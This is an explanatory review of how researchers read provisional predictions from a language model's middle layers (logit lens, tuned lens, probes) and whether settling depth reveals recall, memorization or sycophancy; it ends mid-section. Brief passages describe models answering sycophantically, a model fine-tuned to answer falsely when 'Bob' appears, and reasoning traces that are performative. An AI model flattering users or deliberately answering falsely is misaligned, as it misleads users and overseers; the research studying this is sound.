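# What the layer at which a language model's answer settles can show about how the model reached it

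## How a prediction forms across layers, and what its timing could reveal

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes each token through a series of layers. Researchers can convert the model's internal state after any layer into a provisional answer. This answer often changes from layer to layer, then stops changing some way before the last one. The layer at which it stops changing is called its settling depth. Many studies treat settling depth as a sign of whether the model recalled a fact or guessed, repeated something memorized or worked the answer out, and answered honestly or to please the user. Reading these states requires access to a model's internals, so the evidence comes mostly from models whose developers have published the weights, many with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

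### From a prompt to one token

Almost all of these models are transformers, which turn a prompt into a prediction in a fixed order of steps. The model first splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model examined in the blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table and adds information about the token's position. The resulting vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

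The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, and each of them makes two additions. The attention sublayer brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe attention as mainly routing information between positions, and MLPs as often transforming it and retrieving facts. With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

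$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}.$$

After the last layer, $L$, the model normalizes the vector, which brings it to a standard scale. It then multiplies the vector by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream vector into a score (logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

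$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L)),$$

where LN is the normalization and $W_U$ the unembedding. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The model emits the most probable token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs all the layers again for the next token. A settling depth therefore belongs to a single token, and an answer such as "New York City" has several.

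The prediction comes from the last position of the prompt. In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out for a 32-layer model.

### One question through the layers

The residual stream has the same width after every layer, so a researcher can apply the final normalization and unembedding directly to the vector from a middle layer. This method is called the logit lens. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the result as the token the model would output if it had to answer at that layer.

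Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, traced a question about the capital of Poland layer by layer through GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. The prompt included one solved example (France, Paris). In the first several layers, neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" rises noticeably in the token ranking. At layer 18 the top token is "Poland", the subject of the question. The MLP of layer 19 then adds a vector that makes "Warsaw" the top token, and "Warsaw" stays on top through the final layer, so the settling depth is 19.

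The same researchers tested whether that one vector performs the lookup. When they replaced the MLP outputs of layers 18 to 23 with such a vector while the model read nonsense text that repeated the word "China", "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across the whole set of world capitals, the correct city became the top token in 21.3% of cases, and its average rank improved from roughly 10th to 3rd. The vector evidently performs much of the lookup, though it often fails. Most of the models they tested, up to one with 176 billion parameters, went through the same sequence, first the subject and then the answer, at similar relative depths.

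The layer at which an answer surfaces can differ from the layer at which the model finds it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example of the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the position of "Jordan", the MLPs act much like a database lookup and write many facts about him into the residual stream, including "basketball" and "Chicago". This happens before the prompt has mentioned a sport, and the model retrieves the fact it needs later. A readout at the last position shows the layer at which the model retrieves "basketball" but misses the earlier lookup at "Jordan".

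### Where the idea comes from

The logit lens began with *interpreting GPT*, by nostalgebraist. In GPT-2, the provisional predictions often came close to the final ones well before the last layer, and the later layers seemed to refine a fairly good guess. Engineers had already built early-exit systems, which stop at a middle layer and use the prediction there, and these suggested that easy inputs need less computation. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) measured when predictions settle in image classifiers. Its "prediction depth" is, roughly, the number of layers after which the final class no longer changes. It was small for visually typical images and large for mislabeled or confusing ones. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) claims that four language models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B)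 similarly finish easier tasks at shallower layers than harder ones.

The architecture gives some reason to expect this. A layer can use only what earlier layers have written, so a computation in which each step needs the previous result must spread over several layers, while a single lookup can finish in one. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and read its middle layers with a relative of the logit lens. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top rank at about 71% of the model's depth. The second, 42, followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, appeared only in the final layers. At the other extreme, in the 12-layer model of *Darkness Visible* (2026), "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" from the first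 layer. In the same model, "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, reaches the top rank only at the last layer.

The hypothesis being tested, which generalizes from such cases, is that different ways of reaching an answer finish at different layers, so the layer at which an answer settles can show how the model reached it.

Predictions that look easy to a human reader do not always settle early. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 read a text that contained the phrase "when people say plasma" once and then began to repeat it. The model only had to copy "plasma", and it did, but the word became its top prediction only in the very last layers. It is also not obvious whether a memorized answer should settle early or late. Baldock and colleagues gave random labels to 40% of the training images in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, so that a network could reproduce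 those labels only by memorizing them. Although memory might seem the quicker route, classifiers applied to the early layers tended to put these images in their true class, and the memorized labels took over in later layers.

### Three contrasts and how to label them

To test this idea, researchers need to determine how the model reached an answer without using the layer at which it settled. Calling an answer recalled because it settled early would assume the conclusion. For each of the three contrasts, researchers can label answers using only inputs, outputs and training data.

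A model recalls an answer when it uses an association it learned in training between the subject of the question and the answer. It guesses when it relies on something else, such as the frequency of a word, the phrasing of the question or a habit of choosing option A. A correct answer can be either recalled or guessed. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and picks at random on the rest. It will get another 15% right by luck, so 27% of its right answers are guesses. Researchers can distinguish recall from guessing better by changing the question. They can reword it and shuffle the options, and count an answer as recalled only if the model still gives it. They can also delete the question and leave the options, to see whether cues in the options are enough to produce the answer. Another test is to ask about invented people and places, because any definite answer to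 such a question is a guess.

A memorized answer repeats a particular training example, while a worked-out answer comes from a procedure that would also work on new examples. Recalling that Warsaw is the capital of Poland is also memory, but of a fact that thousands of texts state in different words. To check for a memorized answer, researchers can search the training data for the question if the data are public. Otherwise, they can change the numbers in a problem. A model that solves the well-known version but fails the altered one has probably memorized the answer. The cleanest method is to add training examples that the model can only memorize, as Baldock and colleagues did with their random labels.

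An answer is sycophantic if it follows the user's stated view when the model would answer differently without it. To test for this, a researcher asks the model for the capital of Australia, once on its own and once after "I think it's Sydney", and labels the answer sycophantic if it switches to Sydney. An honest answer here is one that matches what the model says when the user states no view, whether or not it is true. If the user's view happens to agree with the model's own answer, the researcher can't tell from the two runs whether the answer is honest or sycophantic. A switch can also be reasonable when the model was nearly undecided, because the user's opinion is some evidence.

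### What one settling layer is worth

Suppose a researcher has good labels and finds that 60% of recalled answers and 40% of guessed ones settle before layer 20. A new answer, without a label, settles at layer 15. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model recalled it:

$$\frac{P(\text{recalled} \mid \text{early})}{P(\text{guessed} \mid \text{early})} = \frac{P(\text{early} \mid \text{recalled})}{P(\text{early} \mid \text{guessed})} \times \frac{P(\text{recalled})}{P(\text{guessed})}.$$

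The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, here 60/40, or 1.5. If recall and guessing were equally likely beforehand, early settling raises the probability of recall from 50% to 60%. The starting odds matter just as much. If the model recalls only one in five answers of this kind, early settling raises the probability of recall from 20% to 27%, so guessing is still more likely. Going from 50% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of 19, for example if 95% of recalled answers and 5% of guessed ones settled early.

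Published comparisons often report averages, and a difference in averages can be real even when the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. Suppose recalled answers settle at layer 18 on average and guessed ones at layer 20, with both groups following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 layers. With 1,000 answers in each group, the gap is more than seven times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real. But a researcher who uses layer 19 as the cutoff to classify individual answers will classify only 57% of them correctly.

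Other factors that affect the settling layer make it even harder to infer the route. A factor unrelated to the route spreads both groups over more layers and pushes the ratio towards 1, while one correlated with the route can move the ratio away from 1 on its own. Suppose that 70% of answers that are common words settle before layer 20, against 30% of answers that are rare names, and that the route makes no difference. If three quarters of the recalled answers are common words but one quarter of the guessed ones are, then 60% of recalled answers and 40% of guessed ones will settle early. These figures match the first example, but here the settling layer adds no information about recall beyond what the answer word already gives. The assumption about words is plausible, since Gupta and colleagues found that function words reach the top ranks at earlier layers than nouns and verbs do.

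Psychologists have had the same argument about reaction times, and some researchers now explicitly treat layers as a kind of time. Lepori (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested 20 open models in six domains and found that measures of change across layers predicted human processing better than the final layer alone did. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) likewise uses the depth at which a model resolves a word to predict how long people take to read it. So the timing holds some information that the output lacks, but inferring a type of process from it is a further step, and psychologists made mistakes when they took that step with reaction times.

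In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) had 25 people make 70 choices each between a selfish and a generous division of money. Selfish choices were faster, at 2,822 milliseconds against 3,100 for generous ones, because the experiment contained more trials in which the selfish option was clearly better by the participants' own preferences. They chose it 64% of the time. The difference in speed disappeared once the researchers controlled for how strongly each person preferred one option, so it was not evidence that selfishness is intuitive and generosity takes deliberation. In another experiment, changing only the cost of cooperating let them reproduce, remove or reverse an earlier finding that cooperative choices are faster. In *Commentary: Fairness is intuitive*, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) criticize a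 paper by Cappelen and colleagues that inferred from response times that fairness is intuitive. They argue that this inference is a fallacy, because a choice can be fast without being intuitive, even if intuitive choices are fast.

The nearest counterpart to strength of preference in a language model is final confidence, the probability that the last layer gives to the answer. In image classifiers, Baldock and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between prediction depth and the output margin, the gap between the two highest logits. If language models behave similarly, and if they are more confident when they recall an answer than when they guess, early settling may add no information beyond the output probability. To learn anything about how the model reached its answer, a study has to compare recalled and guessed answers that the model gives with equal confidence.

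## Reading a provisional answer from a middle layer

The layer at which an answer seems to settle depends on the readout, the procedure that turns a middle layer's state into a provisional answer. Researchers mainly use three readouts. The logit lens applies the model's own last step to that state and needs no training. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. A probe is a separate classifier trained on labeled examples. Without training, a readout can miss an answer that the state already contains, but training can lead it to produce an answer that the model has not reached yet.

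### The logit lens

With $h_\ell$ again for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the logit lens gives the probabilities

$$p_\ell^{\text{logit}} = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_\ell)).$$

To see what these probabilities mean, note that the final vector equals the middle one plus everything that the remaining layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the combined attention and MLP output of layer $k$. The logit lens sets this sum to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It gives the output that the model would produce if all later layers added nothing.

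The logit lens works only if the middle layers already use the same coordinates as the unembedding, and the architecture does not guarantee this. *interpreting GPT* points out that each layer could first rotate the vector arbitrarily. The model would still compute exactly the same outputs, but the logit lens would show nonsense. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Its layers add to their input instead of replacing it, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favors many small changes over a few big ones.

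The normalization step is easy to get wrong. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The division changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order, while the weights can change both. Common software returns the last layer's state after normalization, so a researcher who normalizes it again applies the weights twice. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) corrected this error from an earlier version of their paper and measured its effect on eight models from these families. Depending on the model, the last-layer readout matched the model's own top token on 96–100% of test prompts when normalized once and on 16–88% when normalized twice. Settling depth compares every layer with the final answer, so a mistake at the last layer can distort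 the whole measurement.

The lens also shows only single tokens. In a workshop that *PatchLens* describes, a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of long answers, but *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) notes that the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word and not an answer letter. Researchers can instead compare only the letters and rescale their probabilities to add up to one, but this restricted readout always favors some letter, even at layers where the state contains nothing about the answer. In that study of fake-news detection, the large effects differed by at most about 0.05 between the two versions of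 the readout, but the sign of one small effect was not robust.

### Betting against the lens

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed on several later models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next word. One possible reason is that some models use a single matrix both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) gives this explanation for Mamba, a recurrent network whose earliest layers decode to the input. Sharing the matrix is not enough to cause the problem, though, because GPT-2 also shares it and its layers almost never decode to the input.

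Even where the predictions looked sensible, the lens systematically gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large text sample, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and compared the two averages. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

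which is zero when two distributions match and grows as $q$ gives less probability to the tokens that $p$ favors. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means that the lens gave a typical token (in a geometric average weighted by $p$) between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of its final probability. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differ on the same measure by only 0.0068 bits.

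It is tempting to read a trajectory as a record of the model changing its mind as evidence comes in. Belrose and colleagues argue against this with a bet. Suppose the logit lens at layer 10 gives "the" an average probability of 1%, while the final layer gives it 4% and is right on average. A bookmaker who trusts the lens sells tickets for one cent that pay a dollar if the next token is "the". Someone who buys a ticket at every position earns about three cents on each, without reading a word of the text. A rational forecaster can't lose money so predictably. If it expected its probability to rise from 1% to 4%, it would already have raised it, so its current probability must equal the average of its future ones:

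$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{\text{later}} \mid \text{what it knows now}\,] = p_{\text{now}}.$$

The logit lens violates this condition, so its trajectories move partly because of a bias that fades towards the last layer. An answer to which the lens gives too low a probability will appear to settle late, even if the model had all the information it needed much earlier.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to remove this bias. It transforms the middle vector before applying the same last step:

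$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer. Each layer needs its own matrix and vector because the statistics of the residual stream change with depth. In Pythia 12B, for example, two dimensions with very large variance appear at layer 4.

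To fit each pair, the researchers leave the model's weights alone and minimize the average divergence between the model's final distribution $p_L$ and the lens's distribution:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}) \right].$$

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, so the training needs no labels. Where possible, Belrose and colleagues used text held out from the model's own pretraining data. They initialized $A_\ell$ to the identity matrix, so that the tuned lens began the same as the logit lens, and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million in total.

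Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and that its predictions fit the text better in every model they tested, up to 20 billion parameters. In the 12-layer model of *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens's top token after layer 5 was the actual next token 16.2% of the time, against 8.6% for the logit lens. At the last layer the two lenses coincide, and the figure is 39.0%. Belrose and colleagues also found that directions in the residual stream that matter to the tuned lens tend to matter to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at one layer of Pythia 410M.

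Later papers use the name "tuned lens" for somewhat different procedures. Ruscio and Thompson fit the correction to the final residual stream vector, not to the output probabilities. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses a diagonal matrix, which can rescale each coordinate but can't rotate the vector. This version made the middle layers slightly less readable on four of six models. Tuned lens results therefore depend on how the researchers trained the lens.

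### Probes

A probe replaces the unembedding with a new classifier. For a question with four options, a linear probe has four rows of weights, one for each option:

$$p_\ell^{\text{probe}} = \text{softmax}(C_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell).$$

Researchers run the model on many labeled questions, save the state after layer $\ell$, and adjust $C_\ell$ and $c_\ell$ until the probe assigns high probability to the right labels. They then measure the probe's accuracy on new questions and repeat this at the other layers. They can train a probe for any property they have labels for, including one that no single token expresses, such as whether a statement is true.

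The meaning of a probe's answer depends on these labels. A probe trained with the correct answers as labels tests whether the state contains enough information to find the truth. To find out when the model's own choice becomes predictable, researchers have to use the model's final answers instead. The difference is largest where a model gives wrong answers. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size, to answer falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and correctly for "Alice". Linear probes trained only on "Alice" prompts could still recover the correct answers from the model's state on "Bob" prompts, even though the model went on to answer falsely.

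A probe's design can matter as much as the layer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Boppana and colleagues in which one probe architecture reached 87.98% accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and another reached 31.85%. A stronger probe may find the answer at a layer where a weak one fails, but it is also more able to compute the answer itself.

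### Readouts that run ahead of the model

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) compared the logit lens on Gemma-2-2B with a more powerful readout, a small neural network that corrects the middle vector before the unembedding. Billa trained this network to produce the correct next token. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", it produced the right token more than 90% of the time at layer 5, while the logit lens produced none before layer 18 of 26. Billa concludes that the answer is present early in a nonlinear form, which later layers convert into one that the unembedding can read.

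The network may also have supplied part of the answer itself. On geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", its best accuracy was 100%, while Gemma completed only 60.1% correctly. With a gap of 40 percentage points, the readout can't be showing only what the model is about to output. The network may have learned which country goes with which city, and at an early layer it would need little more than the city's name. Billa's logit lens figures also call for some caution, because on geography the lens reached only 28.0% at layer 25, apparently the last layer, where it should match the model's own 60.1%. The cause could be normalizing twice or a numbering that counts the embedding as layer 0.

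A standard precaution is to train a second probe of the same design on random labels. If it does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy comes from its capacity to memorize and is weak evidence about the model. Ruscio and Thompson trained one probe to pick out the correct answer from other answers to the same kind of question, and a control probe with a randomly chosen candidate marked as correct. This control can detect memorization, but it is less useful for detecting a probe that learns a real rule, such as the order of the weekdays, because random labels contain no rule to learn.

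The tuned lens isn't trained on the correct answers, but it can still show an answer before the model has computed it, because its training rewards using any feature of the state that correlates with the final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt where the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. The logit lens shows "Mars" and then "red", but produces only fragments of words before 58% of the depth. According to the researchers, the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of word is coming, here a color, and then gives the most likely word of that kind.

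If they are right, the tuned lens can show the final answer early by luck. If the planet had been Neptune, the lens might have shown "red" at the same early layers and switched to "blue" only once the model had identified the planet. The two answers would settle at very different layers, even though the model took the same steps to reach them, because "red" is a good first guess for a color. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage comes almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt.

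Claims about what models guess first depend on which lens is used. With the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that the top predictions in early layers were mostly very common tokens. With the logit lens, most top predictions in the same layers were tokens outside the thousand most frequent. They attribute the second result to the logit lens's inability to decode early states, which is plausible given its record. But a constant in the tuned lens that pulls every early prediction towards the average output would also favor common tokens, so neither lens clearly shows what the model guesses in those layers.

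Anthropic's researchers prefer a third kind of lens, the Jacobian lens, for studying intermediate steps. They measure how a small change in the state after layer $\ell$ changes the final-layer state at the same position and later ones, average this effect over 1,000 text passages, and use the resulting matrix in place of $A_\ell$, with no constant. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens recovered known intermediate results better than the other two lenses on all six sets of prompts. The tuned lens did worst at this, but it was the best at predicting the model's output at every depth. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens predicted the output worse than even the logit lens, so it is a poor choice for finding the layer at which the final answer settles. Barez and colleagues also note that its readouts are noisy in early layers and converge to the model's output in the last ones.

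### Patchscopes and the agreement checks

If an answer appears at the same layer under several readouts, it is less likely to be an artifact of one of them. Besides the lenses and probes, researchers can compare readouts from Patchscopes, which inserts the middle vector into a separate run of a model with a prompt meant to elicit the vector's content. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives "The multi-tokens present here are" as an example. The readout is the next token the second run produces. Because several more layers process the vector first, Patchscopes can describe information that does not line up with the unembedding, but it can also finish a computation that the original run had only started.

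Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of readouts on recent models, as part of a study of whether a model settles on its answer before its written reasoning states it. They applied the logit lens at the end of each reasoning step and counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They then checked these yes-or-no labels against two other readouts. Patchscopes agreed with the logit lens on 75.6% of 8,864 steps at middle layers and on 74.7% at the final layer, across three models and seven benchmarks. A tuned lens agreed on at least 99.2% in each of four tests, which covered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

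When Patchscopes and the logit lens disagreed, Patchscopes was nearly always the one that detected the answer. The logit lens alone detected it on 0.0% of steps at middle layers and 1.5% at the final layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, so an answer it detects is probably there. But a readout that never detected anything would also score 0.0% at the middle layers. To rule this out, one needs to know how often the logit lens detected the answer at those layers.

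The disagreements at the final layer are also hard to interpret. The logit lens matches the model's actual next token there more than 99% of the time, so the disagreements are unlikely to come from errors in reading that token. But at the end of a reasoning step, the next token usually begins another step rather than giving the answer. Patchscopes may have found an answer already stored in the model for later use, or the second run may have computed it.

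The 99.2% agreement between the tuned lens and the logit lens is weaker evidence for the logit lens than it seems. Li and colleagues trained their tuned lens on 30 example problems, far less text than Belrose and colleagues used. If they also started from the identity matrix, the tuned lens may have stayed close to the logit lens, which alone would explain the agreement. Apart from the normalization, both lenses are also linear, so they could miss the same nonlinear information. The agreement therefore does not rule out a systematic bias from the logit lens's assumption of linearity, as Li and colleagues conclude it does.

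Even in a fair comparison, two readouts can agree on nearly all yes-or-no labels and still disagree on the layer at which an answer settles. Suppose that in a 32-layer model the answer's probability passes 0.3 at layer 24 under the logit lens and at layer 18 under the tuned lens, and stays above it in both. A researcher who compares the lenses only at layers 16 and 28 will find perfect agreement, because both give "no" at layer 16 and "yes" at layer 28. Comparing every layer doesn't solve the problem if most steps never reach the threshold. If the answer passes it on only 4% of steps, a six-layer gap on each of those steps lowers overall agreement by just 0.75 percentage points, to 99.25%. To validate a settling depth, researchers have to compare the settling layers for each answer.

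### How far the choice of lens moves the layer

The few direct comparisons of the logit lens and the tuned lens give different results. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the computation of a word's opposite becomes visible only at layers 9 to 11 under the logit lens, and six layers earlier under a tuned lens. Billa found a shift of two to five layers in Gemma-2-2B. But *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens had no significant effect on its layer-by-layer results, though this was an exploratory check on 100 prompts with a single training run.

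A shift of several layers doesn't affect comparisons between answers, such as recalled and guessed ones, if it is the same for all of them. But a lens can shift some answers more than others, which can change the result. Belrose and colleagues measured settling depth in Pythia 12B with both the tuned lens and the logit lens, and compared it with how late in training the model had fixed its answer to each question. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, questions that the model learned late settled later under the tuned lens, with a rank correlation of 0.585, but earlier under the logit lens, with a correlation of −0.340. The sign also differed between the lenses on QNLI, another of the 11 tasks. In at least one comparison of correct and hallucinated answers, which group settles first depends on which of two lenses is used.

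The logit lens often detects an answer too late, and trained readouts can detect it too early, so reporting both gives a rough range for the layer at which the answer settles. If recalled answers settle earlier than guessed ones under both methods, or later under both, the choice of readout is unlikely to explain the difference.

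## Turning a trajectory into a single layer number

A readout gives one provisional prediction per layer, so a researcher still needs a rule to reduce the trajectory to one settling depth. On the same trajectory, the rules in use can disagree by half the depth of the model. Take a model with ten layers that finally answers B:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
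| Top token | the | A | B | B | A | B | B | B | B | B |
| Divergence (bits) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows how far the provisional probabilities are from the final ones. B first ranks highest at layer 3, falls below A at layer 5 and regains the top rank at layer 6, while the probabilities keep changing until the end. Depending on the rule, the answer settles at layer 3, 6 or 8.

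### Rules that look only at the top token

The first-match rule takes the earliest layer whose top token is the final answer, here layer 3. It ignores later changes, including the switch to A. It can also count a coincidental match as settling. The tuned lens mostly shows very common tokens in early layers, so a final answer such as "the" may match at layer 1, before the model has used much of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues still recorded the earliest layer at which the final token crossed a given rank threshold, because they wanted to find the minimum computation needed to produce it. Recording the last crossing instead gave qualitatively similar results.

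The permanent-match rule takes the earliest layer from which the top token equals the final answer all the way to the end:

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : t_j = t_L \text{ for all } j \ge \ell\},$$

where $t_j$ is the top token after layer $j$. In the example this is layer 6.

Baldock and colleagues defined an early version of this rule, called prediction depth, for image classifiers. For each image, they took the network's state after a given layer and found the 30 training images with the closest states at that layer. The most common class among these neighbors was the provisional prediction. This method is called a k-nearest-neighbor probe, here with k = 30. An image has prediction depth $\ell$ if the probe's prediction differs from the network's final class after layer $\ell-1$ but matches it after layer $\ell$ and every later one. The depth is 0 if the predictions of all the probes match the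 final class, including the one on the raw input. The probes' accuracy hardly depended on k, and the depths were highly consistent across random seeds. But the method does not use the network's own output weights, so a probe can predict the final class at a layer where the network could not yet output it.

Language-model studies usually still require lasting agreement but use a lens instead of the neighbors. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, use a tuned lens and compare only the answer letters of multiple-choice questions. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) calls the resulting layer the saturation layer and applies the same rule to lower-ranked tokens. In its example, the top token "toy" stays fixed from layer 44, the second-ranked "ball" from layer 45 and the third-ranked "ribbon" from layer 46.

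*Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) counts the matching layers backwards from the last one and reports them as a share of all the model's layers, so a larger number means earlier settling. The share in the ten-layer example is 0.5. The result still depends on the readout. For one prediction of OLMo3-7B, a 32-layer model, the paper compares three readouts at every fourth layer. The final token appears from layer 16 on with the paper's own readout, from layer 20 with the Jacobian lens and from layer 24 with the logit lens.

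A brief reversal can greatly change the permanent-match depth. If A narrowly led at layer 9, the settling depth would be 10 instead of 6. It therefore helps to report a second number. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, measured the gap between the layer where the correct token first ranked top and the layer where it became final. Without the reversal, this gap is three layers in the example. On questions about a set of documents, the gap was widest when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt. The correct token first ranked top at a similar layer as for other positions, but took many more layers to become final.

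Another option is to count how often the prediction changes, as *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) does for 24-layer models that make predictions from tables. The prediction changes four times in the ten-layer example. The same paper notes that a model's confidence can keep changing after the predicted class settles, which no rule based on the top token can detect.

### Rules that use the probabilities

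Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compare the whole distribution at each layer with the final one. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D_\ell = H\!\left(\frac{p_\ell + p_L}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_\ell) + H(p_L)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that share no tokens. The settling depth is the first layer at which it falls to 0.5 or less. In the example this happens at layer 3.

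Using the lowest divergence reached so far, $\min_{j \le \ell} D_j$, does not make Chen and colleagues' rule stricter, although they call it strict for that reason. This minimum falls to the threshold at the same layer where the divergence first does, and a later rise, like the one at layer 4, doesn't change the result. A strict version would also require every later layer to stay within the threshold, which gives layer 8.

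The difference affects which tokens they call "deep-thinking", meaning tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B). They relate the share of such tokens to accuracy. Their illustration uses ten layers and a cutoff at 80% of the depth, or layer 8. With that cutoff, the B in the example is a deep-thinking token under the strict version but not under the rule they use.

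The strict version is also sensitive to the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.45 bits moves the settling depth from layer 8 to layer 9, and raising it to 0.55 moves it to layer 6. The unit matters too, because a threshold of 0.5 with natural logarithms equals 0.72 bits, which moves the settling depth to layer 3. If the final layer gives B a probability of nearly 1, a middle layer must give B about 29% to meet a threshold of 0.5 bits, but only about 12% to meet one of 0.5 in natural units.

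A top-token rule can place settling earlier or later than a divergence rule does. If a middle layer gives B 20% and every other token less, B is already the top token, but the layer's divergence from a final layer that gives B 100% is still 0.61 bits. If A and B are nearly tied, a tiny change can swap the top token while the divergence stays close to zero.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses only the entropy. It defines "collapse depth" as the first layer at which the entropy falls below a threshold. A program can compute this before the model has finished, because it doesn't require the final output. But the measure doesn't account for which token the layer favors, so a layer that strongly favors A would count as settled even if the model goes on to answer B.

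When only two answers matter, a researcher can follow the margin between them:

$$\delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{B}) - \log p_\ell(\text{A}).$$

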